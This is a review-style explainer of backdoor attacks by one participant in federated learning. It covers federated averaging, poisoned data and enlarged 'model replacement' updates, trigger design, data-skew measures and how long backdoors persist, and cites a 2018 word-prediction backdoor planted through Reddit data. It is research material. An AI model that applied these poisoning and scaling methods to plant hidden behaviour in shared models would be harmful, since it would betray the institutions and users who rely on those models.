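# Backdoor attacks from one participant in federated learning with differing data sources

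## Joint training, backdoors and differences between data sources

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A central server holds the shared model. The participants, which most papers call clients, download the current version, train it on their own data and send back only the changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does with an input. A phone keyboard can learn next-word prediction this way from what millions of people type, without anyone uploading a message. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, describes banks training a shared fraud detector and hospitals a shared diagnostic model without pooling their records.

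The server cannot inspect the data because they stay at each hospital. If someone doctors a few hundred scans at one hospital, the shared model may learn a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, from those scans. Every other hospital then receives the backdoor when it next downloads the model. The honest hospitals' updates also differ quite a lot from one another, since their patients and scanners differ, which makes the poisoned update harder to find.

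### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) proposed the standard procedure, federated averaging, for training on phones. In each round, the server sends the shared model to a random fraction of the participants. Each of them trains it on their own data by stochastic gradient descent. The participant takes a small batch of examples, works out which change in the parameters would reduce the model's error on that batch, and takes a small step in that direction. They repeat this until they have gone through their data one or more times, then return their update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one they received. The server adds the average of the updates to the shared model and begins the next round.

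In symbols, with Gₜ for the shared model in round t and Δₖ for the update from participant k:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

nₖ is the number of training examples that participant k holds, and n is the total across all participants in the round, so a participant with more data has more influence. McMahan and colleagues average the trained models rather than the changes, which gives the same result because every participant starts the round from the same model.

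A real model has millions of parameters, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose its value is 0.50, and three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patient records return changes of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05. Weighted by each hospital's share of the records (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), the changes average 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.02, so the parameter moves to 0.52. The smallest hospital returned the largest change, but its weight reduced its contribution from 0.20 to 0.02.

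Many security papers drop the weights and count every participant equally, so the average change is 0.05 and the parameter moves to 0.55. The choice matters because participants report the size of their own data. If the smallest hospital claimed 9,100 records instead of 100, the weighted rule would give it 91% of the total weight and move the parameter to 0.68. Equal weights remove the incentive to exaggerate, which is why Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use them in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences. They also found that some published backdoor experiments use the weighted rule and others use equal weights, which is one of several reasons why results from different papers are not directly comparable.

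Another setting is the server's learning rate, which scales the average update before the server adds it to the shared model. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) worked with 100 participants on an image task, drew ten per round, and divided the sum of the ten updates by 100, so the shared model moved only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models. In the hospital example, the result would be 0.505 instead of 0.55. A low rate slows both honest and poisoned learning.

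McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks produces a useful model. They trained each network on a different set of 600 images of handwritten digits. The averaged model performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. Every round of federated averaging starts from a common model, so averaging can combine what participants learned separately. This can include a backdoor, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed a single participant can implant.

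### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

Backdoor attacks are older than their use against federated learning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays a contractor to train a neural network and checks the result on validation examples the contractor has never seen. A malicious contractor wants to deliver a network that meets two conditions. F is the network that honest training would have produced, F′ is the one the contractor delivers, and P(x) = 1 when an input x carries the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor.

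- The accuracy of F′ on the customer's validation examples is at least a*, the level at which the customer accepts the work.
- For every input with P(x) = 1, F′(x) = l(x) ≠ F(x), where l(x) is a label of the attacker's choosing.

Their best-known demonstration is a classifier for US traffic signs that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a sticker on it. Backdoors with triggers such as a yellow Post-it note reduced accuracy on ordinary signs by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the network in the usual way would have had no reason to reject it. In federated learning, all the participants are in the customer's position. Bagdasaryan and colleagues keep both conditions and add persistence, which means that the backdoor should keep working for many rounds after the attacker's last contribution.

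Experiments rarely meet the second condition for every input, so they report how often it holds. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that receive the attacker's chosen label, and main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the attacker's label is "bird" and a tenth of the test images show birds, including those images would give even a model with no backdoor a success rate of about 10%, because it would label them correctly. *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021), a study of how differing data affect backdoors, leaves such images out.

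Papers measure backdoor success in different ways. Most attacks try to send images of every class to one label, but Dao and colleagues point to a well-known attack whose evaluation converts only one chosen class into another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report "backdoor accuracy" on 1,000 test images, which are rotated and cropped versions of three photographs held out from the attacker's training data. A score near 100% on such a set is good evidence that the backdoor works on those three scenes, but weaker evidence that it works on green cars in general.

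Unlike a backdoor, availability poisoning, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls it, degrades the model on all inputs, making it unusable. Routine accuracy measurements show the damage, so the attack is comparatively easy to notice, and in federated learning it usually requires control of a large percentage of the participants. Gu and colleagues discuss an intermediate case from earlier work on collaborative training, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made the model misclassify one target class 99% of the time. This attack used no trigger, so a validation set with examples of that class would have exposed it. A backdoor escapes this test because the validation set contains few or no triggered inputs.

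Adversarial examples resemble backdoors more closely. They are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. The attacker doesn't tamper with the model but finds weak spots in its boundaries between classes after training, whereas a backdoor attack moves those boundaries during training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Using adversarial examples, the attacker would have to deface hundreds of billboards, but a backdoor in the shared model would make every car that runs it misclassify the unaltered advertisement.

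Backdoors can be hard to distinguish from adversarial examples in experiments. Some recent attacks optimise the trigger against the current shared model instead of fixing it in advance. When Dao and colleagues tested such triggers on small photographs, the attack success rate reached up to 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the optimised pattern was already an adversarial example for the clean model. For these attacks, a high success rate is little evidence that the poisoning worked unless the rate on an unpoisoned model is also reported.

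### Added triggers and natural ones

An attacker can add a trigger to an input or use a feature that some inputs already have. Added triggers are usually small patches. Gu and colleagues put a small mark in the corner of digit images. Dao and colleagues put a five-by-five-pixel square, covering 25 of 1,024 pixels, on photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. An added trigger works whatever the image shows, but someone has to place it on the input to use the backdoor.

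With natural triggers, which the literature calls semantic, the attacker can skip that step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose three features found in CIFAR-10: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). They trained the attacker's model to label such cars "bird". Any driver of a green car would then trigger the backdoor unknowingly. The same approach works on text, where a keyboard can suggest a word chosen by the attacker to anyone who types the start of a particular sentence. However, a natural feature may also occur in the honest participants' data with its correct label, and training on that data then counteracts the backdoor. For their main experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged the data so that only the attacker had images with the chosen feature.

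The division is not always clear. Unusual glasses that only the attacker owns add something to the scene but require no tampering with the digital image, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues count them as semantic. The sticker on the stop sign could be put in either category. To interpret an experiment, a reader needs to know whether the attacker must have access to the input when the model is used, and whether honest participants are likely to hold examples that contradict the backdoor.

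### Poisoning the data and poisoning the training

A participant's update depends on its training examples and how it trains on them. Data poisoning changes only the examples, and the participant then trains exactly as the server prescribes. To add a trigger, the attacker pastes a patch onto some of the local images and gives them the target label. If the trigger is a feature that some images already have, such as a green car, the attacker only needs to give those images the target label. In a variant that NIST describes as more realistic, the attacker cannot change the labels and usually needs more poisoned examples.

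In model poisoning, the attacker also changes the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the error function that training minimises, or alters the update after training. The simplest alteration is to multiply the update by a constant. Suppose that the server counts all three hospitals equally, and the hospital with the change of +0.20 sends +0.60 instead. Multiplying by three cancels the server's division by three, so the hospital's full change of +0.20 enters the average. The average becomes (0.60 − 0.10 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.18, and the parameter moves from 0.50 to 0.68 instead of 0.55.

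To multiply an update, an attacker must control the participant's software. Bagdasaryan and colleagues have in mind phones that malware has taken over. Data poisoning requires only a way to get examples into the training set, so a hospital that follows the protocol can still be the source of a backdoor without knowing it, because an outsider or a single employee has tampered with its records. Among a few reputable institutions, data poisoning seems the more plausible danger, and results about multiplied updates do not automatically apply to it.

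Sources label these attacks differently. Dao and colleagues separate data poisoning from model poisoning much as above. NIST counts all attacks in which compromised participants send malicious updates as model poisoning, a description broad enough to include updates that come from honest training on bad data. Zawad and colleagues' threat model allows attackers to manipulate everything, but their experiments give malicious and honest participants the same learning settings. The attackers' actions in a study are therefore a safer guide than the name of the attack or the powers granted in the threat model.

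### How participants' data differ

Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed, or IID, when each example is a separate draw from one common source. If a server could shuffle all the examples and distribute them at random, every participant would hold a small but representative sample of the whole. In federated learning the server cannot do this, and a phone, for example, contains what its owner typed. McMahan and colleagues treated it as a defining feature of the setting that no user's data represent the population. Data that are not IID are called non-IID, and they can differ from IID data in several ways.

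Label skew means that some classes are more common at one participant than at another. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that specialises in certain diseases and so has more patients with them. Each disease looks the same at every hospital, and only its frequency varies.

With feature skew, the inputs vary between participants, but everyone would give the same input the same label. The usual example is handwriting, where two people write the same digit with a different slant and stroke thickness. Quantity skew is a difference in the amount of data each participant has. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoor defences, uses the example of a large bank and a small one. These three categories have become the common ones and also appear in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact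 in Federated Learning* (2025).

Real data tend to mix different kinds of skew. Ye and colleagues divide a set of loan applications by the applicant's place of residence into 51 participants, one for each US state and, presumably, one for the District of Columbia. Some states have far more applications than others, and the applicants also differ from state to state. Li and colleagues found both label skew and quantity skew among ten users in a record of clicks on online advertisements.

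*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes two further differences between data sources that most experiments leave out. In the first, participants give the same label to things that look different, such as parked cars with and without snow. Li and colleagues, followed by Ye and colleagues, set this case aside because they associate it with another kind of federated learning, in which the parties hold different facts about the same people. The car example suggests that they dismissed it too quickly. In the second, participants give different labels to the same thing, as when two people would finish a sentence with different words.

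A backdoor can formally belong to that last category. For example, a participant who labels green cars "bird" gives the same input a different label from everyone else. Averaging does not distinguish this from an honest difference of opinion.

The independence assumption in IID can also fail. Phones usually train when they are charging, idle and on free wi-fi, which tends to be at night, so the server receives updates mostly from certain time zones at any one time. Each round therefore samples one region rather than the whole population of users.

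Such differences make training harder even without an attacker. Each participant's training moves the model towards what suits its own data, and the average of the resulting models can be far from the one that would suit everyone. Li and colleagues compared the effects with ten participants, all of whom took part in every round. Label skew did the most damage, especially when each participant held a single class, while feature skew and quantity skew had little effect on the accuracy of federated averaging. An attack experiment on strongly skewed data therefore starts from a weaker model, and the attack may not be the cause of low main-task accuracy.

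### Putting a number on the differences

To ask whether skew helps or hinders an attack, researchers need to vary it in steps. The most transparent method limits the number of classes that a participant may hold. Zawad and colleagues turn that limit into a Heterogeneity Index between 0 and 1:

HI = 1 − (c − 1) / (Cmax − 1)

Here c is the largest number of classes that any participant holds, and Cmax is the number of classes in the whole dataset. For a dataset with ten classes, the index is 0 when c = 10, 1 − 4/9 ≈ 0.56 when c = 5, 0.89 when c = 2, and 1 when c = 1.

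The index is easy to interpret but coarse, since it counts classes and ignores their proportions. Suppose a participant has 1,000 images, of which 991 show cats and one shows each of the nine other classes. This participant holds all ten classes, and if the other participants' data are similarly skewed, each towards a different class, the index is 0. A measure in *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) takes proportions into account. For each participant, it adds up the absolute differences between the local and overall class shares, then averages these sums across participants, weighted by the size of their data. The result lies between 0 and 2. With ten equally common classes overall, participants who hold one class each score 1.8, those with five equal classes score 1.0, and the participant with 991 cat images scores 1.78.

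Most papers report a parameter, α, of the Dirichlet distribution instead of either measure. This distribution is a standard way to draw random shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to give each of 100 participants 500 images with its own mixture of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. As α grows, all participants approach the same mixture, and as it approaches zero, each is left with a single class. The table gives the average make-up of one participant's data for ten equally common classes, when α is the parameter for each class.

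| α | Largest class | Second largest | Third largest | Other seven together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 22% | 14% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 19% | 14% | 38% |

Under a perfectly even split, each class would make up 10% of a participant's images. At α = 0.1, a participant with 500 images has about 335 from one class and about 20 from seven classes combined, so it has very few examples of most classes. At α = 1.0, it has a fair number of images from nearly every class. These figures are averages, and individual participants vary a good deal.

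Some of the backdoor papers that Dao and colleagues reviewed set α to 0.2, others to 0.5 and others to 0.9. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, although at that setting about a quarter of a typical participant's data still falls outside its three main classes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9, which is close to the mildest row of the table.

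Worse, the same α can produce different splits in different papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* gives every class the parameter α, as in the table. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the overall class shares, so with ten equal classes each class gets a parameter of α/10, and their α = 1 produces the mixture in the row for 0.1. Li and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, divide each class separately among the participants. With many participants, the mixtures are roughly as in the table, but the participants no longer hold equal amounts of data. At α = 0.1 and ten classes, the typical deviation from the average holding is about as large as the average. An experiment presented as varying only label skew then also varies quantity skew. Values of α can be compared within one paper, but comparing them between papers requires checking the splitting procedures first.

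### Simulated differences and natural ones

All these procedures split up an ordinary dataset, but some datasets already have natural divisions. Researchers can split the handwritten characters in FEMNIST by writer, the tweets in Sentiment140 by user, and Reddit comments by author. The versions that Dao and colleagues use have 3,550, 660,120 and 83,293 participants, respectively. The differences between these participants come from actual people, so researchers don't choose how large they are.

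Li and colleagues defend simulation because it lets researchers vary one kind of skew while holding the rest fixed, and include any number of participants. They add that real federated data are hard to obtain because of the privacy rules that motivate federated learning, but concede that simulated splits may miss the complexity of real distributions. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that most such experiments had concentrated on label skew, although real datasets probably contain several kinds of skew at once.

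Li and colleagues distributed the FEMNIST writers at random among only ten participants, so each received digits from many people. In groups of that size, much of the natural variation in handwriting averages out, and federated averaging reached 99.4% accuracy. This pooling may partly explain their finding that feature skew does little harm. Giving each participant only one writer would be a harder test.

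The common measures are not much help with such data either. Zawad and colleagues put the original FEMNIST split at a Heterogeneity Index of 0.2, which corresponds to a limit of about 50 of the 62 character classes per participant, and the Sentiment140 split at 0.0. Both figures measure only label skew, so differences in handwriting between participants who write the same characters do not raise the index.

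## How one participant's poisoned examples enter the shared model

The poisoned examples stay with the participant, and only their effect on the model's parameters reaches the server. For example, an attacker may want the shared model to label green cars "bird". When the server selects the attacker's device for a round, the device trains the shared model on batches that mix green cars labelled "bird" with correctly labelled images. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 20 of the 64 images in each batch were backdoor images. The mislabelled cars train the model to answer "bird" for green cars, while the correctly labelled images keep its other answers roughly the same. After a few passes, the local model reliably labels green cars "bird" and still classifies other images well.

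The device's update is one long list of numbers, with nothing to mark which part came from the green cars. The next shared model contains whatever part of the backdoor survives the averaging. Honest participants start training from that model and return only the changes they make, so the backdoor stays in place unless their training happens to counteract it.

### How often one participant counts, and for how much

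If the server weights updates equally, each participant's update makes up 1/m of the average in a round with m participants. If the server picks those m at random from a total of N, it picks any given participant in a fraction m/N of the rounds. Over a long training run, one participant therefore supplies 1/m × m/N = 1/N of everything the server averages, regardless of m. But m still matters a lot to an attacker, because a smaller m means fewer, larger contributions and a longer average wait for the first one.

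| Setting | Share of the average when drawn | Chance of being drawn in a round | Chance of never being drawn in 50 rounds | Rounds needed to move the model halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hospitals, all in every round | 20% | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| 100 participants, 10 drawn | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | about 70 |
| 80,000 phones, 100 drawn | 1% | 0.125% | 94% | about 55,000 |

The last column rests on two simplifying assumptions. The attacker aims at the same backdoored model every time, and the honest participants' updates move the shared model neither toward that model nor away from it. Each poisoned update then closes 1/m of the remaining distance between the shared model and the attacker's, so a fraction (1 − 1/m)ᵏ of the distance is left after k poisoned updates. An attacking hospital that contributes a fifth of every average moves the shared model more than halfway by the fourth round, since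 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. An attacker who is one of 100 participants, and is drawn in one round out of ten, must be drawn seven times to do the same, which takes about 70 rounds.

That participant is also almost certain to be selected at least once. The probability that the server passes it over in all 50 rounds is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and on average it takes part in five rounds.

The server draws a single phone among 80,000 about once every 800 rounds, and the phone then supplies 1% of that round's average. Moving the shared model halfway would take 69 draws. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the length of training for common image and word-prediction tasks at under 10,000 rounds. In 10,000 rounds, the server would draw the phone 12 or 13 times, and the shared model would cover about 12% of the distance. An attacker who can only put bad examples on one phone therefore has very little hope of success in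 this setting, but would have a good deal at one of five hospitals.

### Why averaging dilutes data poisoning

The attack success rate does not usually rise in proportion to how far the shared model moves towards a backdoored one, because a classifier scores each class and answers with the highest-scoring one. Suppose the shared model gives a green car a score of 5 for "car" and 1 for "bird", and the attacker's local model gives it 1 and 6. If scores changed in proportion to the parameters, applying a tenth of the attacker's update would produce scores of 4.6 and 1.5, and the answer would still be "car". The label would flip only after the shared model had moved about 44% of the way to the attacker's. Scores in real networks change less regularly, and some images flip sooner than others, but a small share of one poisoned update can easily cause no visible change in the attack success rate.

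Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that when the server drew one attacker in one round, and the attacker had poisoned only the training data, the shared model did not pick up the backdoor. They also report that data poisoning gets much weaker as the server draws more participants per round, as expected from the 1/m share.

A lone attacker can have more effect when the server draws it repeatedly. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review with new experiments on attacks by several participants, also tested a lone attacker for comparison. They split each dataset among 100 participants (Dirichlet α = 0.5), drew ten per round and weighted them equally. The attacker used a small patch of four bars as its trigger and sent its updates without enlarging them. Over 200 rounds, the server would draw it 20 times on average. Its average success rate at the end ranged from 30% to 87%, depending on the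 images and the network. If each draw moves the shared model a tenth of the remaining distance to the attacker's model, 20 draws cover 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of the original distance, so partial to high success is about what one would expect.

Some of those runs involve more than data poisoning. On handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the attacker made two passes through its data, like the other participants. On the CIFAR-10 photographs it made six, which requires some control over the training software.

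Honest training between poisoned updates also undoes part of the backdoor. Lian and colleagues repeated the test with the same expected number of poisoned updates, but concentrated in 20 consecutive rounds instead of spread over 200. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 52% to 74% with one network and from 46% to 67% with another. A hospital that joins every round resembles the attacker in the 20-round test, but its update has twice the weight in the average. The comparison suggests that small, stable groups of institutions are more exposed to plain data poisoning than large pools of devices, although Lian and colleagues did not test a group of five.

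### Enlarging the update

An attacker who controls the software can cancel the division by m. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the technique model replacement, because the aim is to make the next shared model equal to the attacker's local one. The averaging formula gives the required factor. Write η for the server's learning rate and m for the number of participants in the round:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η / m) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

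Let the attacker be participant m, let X be the backdoored model that its local training produced, and let H stand for the sum of all the honest updates. The attacker wants Gₜ₊₁ to equal X:

X = Gₜ + (η / m) · (Δₘ + H)

Solving for the update that the attacker has to send gives

Δₘ = (m / η) · (X − Gₜ) − H

The attacker does not know H. Bagdasaryan and colleagues drop it, on the grounds that honest updates nearly cancel one another once the shared model is close to its final state. By then each participant's training mostly reflects the quirks of its own data, and the quirks point in different directions. This leaves

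Δₘ ≈ (m / η) · (X − Gₜ)

X − Gₜ is the update that the attacker would have sent without tampering, so the scaling factor is m/η. With a server learning rate (η) of 1, the factor is 5 for an attacker among five hospitals, 10 when the server selects ten participants, and 100 when it selects 100 phones.

Ignoring H is less risky for the attacker than it looks. With the enlarged update, the averaging formula gives Gₜ₊₁ = X + (η / m) · H, which is the attacker's model plus the honest participants' ordinary progress for that round. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the attacker's local value was 0.70, but the tripled update moved the shared parameter to 0.68. The difference of about 0.02 is the honest hospitals' combined change of −0.05, divided by three. Early in training, honest updates are large and mostly agree, so the second term can move the model far from X. The attack therefore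 works best late in training, and many deployed systems continue to train their models after release.

The factor also need not be exact. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiments, full replacement required a factor of 100, but smaller factors already produced high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not ruin the shared model's ordinary accuracy.

Enlarging the update removes the dilution but doesn't shorten the wait to be selected. The lone phone among 80,000 still takes part about once in 800 rounds, and there is a 37% chance that it isn't selected at all in 800 rounds. However, it now needs only one turn instead of 69, provided the server accepts an update 100 times the normal size. A cap on update size is an obvious countermeasure. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a defence proposal, still treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as the main attack to withstand.

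### The experiments of 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2018 and published it at a conference in 2020. Their image model has 2.7 million parameters and their text model has 10 million, which is small by present standards, but the experiments are still the usual reference for what a single participant can do.

In the image task, 100 participants held shares of CIFAR-10 with mild label skew (α = 0.9), and the server selected ten of them per round. The attacker trained on 640 ordinary images, as many as each honest participant, plus 27 pictures of green cars for one backdoor or nine pictures of cars in front of a striped wall for another. It also made six passes through the data at a reduced learning rate, while honest participants made two.

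The data for the word-prediction task was naturally split by user. Each participant was a Reddit user with between 150 and 500 posts in November 2017, which gave 83,293 participants with an average of 247 posts each. The server selected 100 participants per round. The attacker wanted the model to make suggestions that an advertiser might well pay for, such as "delicious" after a user typed "pasta from Astoria is". Similar sentences ended in the name of a bank, a phone maker or a search engine.

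In both tasks, Bagdasaryan and colleagues let one attacker take part in one round and multiplied its update by 100. Accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not drop. When the attacker planted ten backdoor sentences at once in a further test, the shared model reached at least 90% accuracy on each, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

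The factor was 100 in both tasks. For text, the server took the plain average of 100 updates. For images, it averaged ten updates with a learning rate of 0.1, and 10 divided by 0.1 is also 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the factor as n/η, where n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate on a different scale, but their formula gives the same numbers as the one above.

The single-round test assumes that the server picks the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also varied the number of attackers and averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds in which the server picked participants at random. In the image task, one attacker among 100 participants using model replacement did as well as 20 who only poisoned their data. In the word task, eight attackers among roughly 80,000 participants reached 50% backdoor accuracy. Data poisoning took 400 attackers to reach that level,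 according to the paper's introduction.

The often-repeated figure of 400 is uncertain, because the results section of the same paper says that data poisoning needed 2.5% of the participants, which would be about 2,000. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many attackers as model replacement.

The server would select one of the eight attackers about once in 100 rounds. If it selected two in the same round, they divided the work so that their updates added up to one backdoored model. Extra attackers therefore gave the attack more chances of being selected but did not make it stronger in a given round. The 50% figure averages rounds before and after the first poisoned update.

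In their 2018 image task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20 data-poisoning participants to match a single one with enlarged updates, whereas the lone attacker in the 2026 experiments of Lian and colleagues had considerable success without enlarging its updates. The server's learning rate probably accounts for much of the difference. In the 2018 task, each poisoned update moved the shared model 1% of the way to the attacker's model, so an attacker selected ten times in 100 rounds would have moved it about 10% of the way. In the 2026 runs, each update counted for 10%, and the attacker sent about 20. Dao and colleagues, who used ten attackers among 100 participants, likewise found that a fixed patch was more successful during the attack when the server's learning rate was higher. Findings that data poisoning is weak should therefore not be assumed to apply to a system that adopts the full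 average every round.

The 2018 image task also favoured the attacker because no other participant had pictures of green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that the attack still succeeds when honest participants hold similar images, though the backdoor does not last as long in the shared model. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted task. This is more realistic than the 2018 setup when the trigger is natural, but it matters less when the trigger is an artificial patch, which honest participants are unlikely to have in their data.

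Later attacks can make poisoned updates look ordinary to the server's detectors. *DOPA* (2025) reports attack success rates of 70–100% in most of its tests with a single malicious participant that the server rarely selects.

### One attacker or several

Most published experiments give the attacker several participants, and some researchers argue that such a team does better by dividing up the trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) cut a patch into four pieces and had each of four attackers train on one piece. They then tested the shared model with the whole patch, which no participant had used. On handwritten digits, the four attackers sent enlarged updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. For comparison, a lone attacker with the whole patch sent one in round 18. After 50 rounds, the divided attack still succeeded 89% of the time and the single attack 21%. Xie and colleagues concluded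 that the divided attack is more effective and more persistent.

The experiments comparing a divided trigger with a whole one were designed to match the total number of poisoned pixels. But in the first set of tests, the shared model received four enlarged poisoned updates when the trigger was divided and only one when it was whole. In the second set, all the attackers joined every round, so four of the ten updates in each average were poisoned with the divided trigger, compared with one for the whole trigger. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of dividing the trigger from the effect of having four attackers.

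Dao and colleagues had already found that a divided trigger can do worse than a whole one. In their tests, the server drew attackers at random, and both kinds of trigger had the same total number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, with ten attackers among 100 participants, the divided trigger succeeded 38% of the time near the end of the attack, and the whole one 58%. On the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65%. They attribute the gap to the pieces reinforcing one another only when the attackers take part together, which random draws seldom allow. The divided attack may also have done worse because each of its poisoned images carried a smaller patch.

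Lian and colleagues examined nineteen studies of coordinated attacks and found none that compared a divided trigger with the whole trigger used by the same attackers. In November 2026, they supplied that comparison with 875 runs, paired so that the compared versions share the same participants, data and sequence of draws. One version has a single attacker with the whole patch, another has four attackers with the whole patch, and a third gives each of the four one piece. The table shows average attack success rates after 200 rounds of random draws, without any defence.

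| Images and network | One attacker, whole patch | Four attackers, whole patch | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 87% | 99% | 100% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| Clothing, simple network | 64% | 98% | 99% |
| Clothing, convolutional network | 30% | 94% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52% | 87% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46% | 81% | 75% |

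Increasing the number of attackers from one to four raised the success rate in every row and every repetition. The main experiment, in which no attacker enlarged its updates, also included runs with forced participation and measurements after 100 honest rounds. Across all its settings, the average gain ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points. The gain was smallest where the lone attacker's success rate was already above 90%, which left little room for improvement. Lian and colleagues also report a larger maximum gain of 83.4 points, but that compares one attacker with fourteen.

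Dividing the patch mattered less. The steep drops for the two convolutional networks came mostly from the experimenters' choice to tune the number of local passes for the whole patch. With six passes for both versions, the divided patch did as well as the whole one or slightly better. Dividing a trigger could even help if the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, dividing a trigger with four pieces in the corners of the image raised its score by 16.6 points after 100 honest rounds, while dividing the compact patch lowered it by 9.6 points. Models trained on the divided patch also tended to learn each piece as a separate trigger. A single piece typically worked 86% as well as the full patch, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole patch.

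So the number of attackers matters a great deal, but this could be because there are several of them or because they send more poisoned updates. When participants are drawn at random, four attackers send about 80 poisoned updates in 200 rounds, and a single attacker sends about 20. Lian and colleagues separated the two explanations in a version of the original *DBA* test with enlarged updates on CIFAR-10. In one setup, four attackers with the whole patch sent one update each, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. In another, a single attacker sent all four updates. Immediately after the last update, the single attacker was ahead by 3.5 points. After 100 honest rounds it was behind by 6.1 points on average, though in some repetitions it was still ahead. A single attacker that sent only one update was 22.8 points behind the four attackers at that stage.

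Most of the team's advantage in this test came from having four injections, so what matters for a lone participant is how many rounds it joins. A hospital that trains in every round can inject each time, so results from multi-attacker experiments may be more relevant to it than the number of attackers suggests. Those results overstate the danger from a lone phone in a large pool, because it cannot arrange to take part four times in seven rounds.

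Lian and colleagues compared one attacker injecting four times with four attackers injecting once each on only one dataset and network, always with enlarged updates. They did not match the number of turns for ordinary, unenlarged updates, the case that matters most for a hospital whose data someone has tampered with. They repeated each setting only five times. All their experiments used patches on images and federated averaging, which leaves text, natural triggers and other training rules untested.

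Most tests of backdoors in federated learning use patches or other artificial patterns that are unlikely to occur in practice, as Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) point out in *Beyond Corner Patches*. They used an image editor to add sunglasses to photographs of faces and a small blue cap symbol above stop signs, and the shared model learned these triggers too, with high success rates. But their attacker controlled 10–20% of the participants and altered the training procedure as well as the data. The 2018 experiment with green cars comes closer to a natural trigger planted by one participant, though the attacker multiplied its update by 100.

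## Why a backdoor lasts or fades after the poisoning stops

In the 2018 experiments, one enlarged update planted the green-car backdoor, and its success rate then fell over the following rounds even though nobody was trying to remove it. An attacker often cannot keep renewing a backdoor, because a phone may drop out of the pool or a hospital may correct the tampered records. The other participants' own training then determines whether they still have the backdoor months later.

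### Measuring persistence

Lian and colleagues define persistence after t rounds as the shared model's attack success rate in round T + t, where T is the last round in which the server averages a poisoned update and every later update is honest. They call success while poisoning continues "exposure". Exposure can look like persistence on a graph, because an attacker who returns every ten rounds can keep the success rate of a fast-fading backdoor steady. Of the nineteen studies of coordinated attacks that they reviewed, twelve report no period with only honest updates, so those twelve provide no evidence about persistence.

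Papers that do measure it often report a lifespan, which is the number of honest rounds for which the success rate stays above a threshold. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, set the threshold at 50%, and several later papers copied them. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, write the definition as

L(γ) = max{t : success rate in round t > γ} − t₀

where γ is the threshold and t₀ is the round in which the poisoning ends. This formula picks out the last round above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe the lifespan in words as the first round below it, although their formula, too, gives the last round above. The two readings agree if success declines smoothly, but it often doesn't.

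An experiment with a single attacker shows how much the threshold matters. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) had four agencies train a model to spot crimes in surveillance video. Each agency had footage of different types of crime, and all four joined every round. One agency labelled crimes filmed in low light as normal footage. It also enlarged its updates by half and confined them to parameters that training rarely changes, so this was model poisoning. The table covers the setting in which the backdoor lasted longest, where the agency poisoned only some rounds during the attack.

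| Threshold | Honest rounds until the success rate settled below it | Total honest rounds above it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 3 |
| 40% | 20 | 16 |
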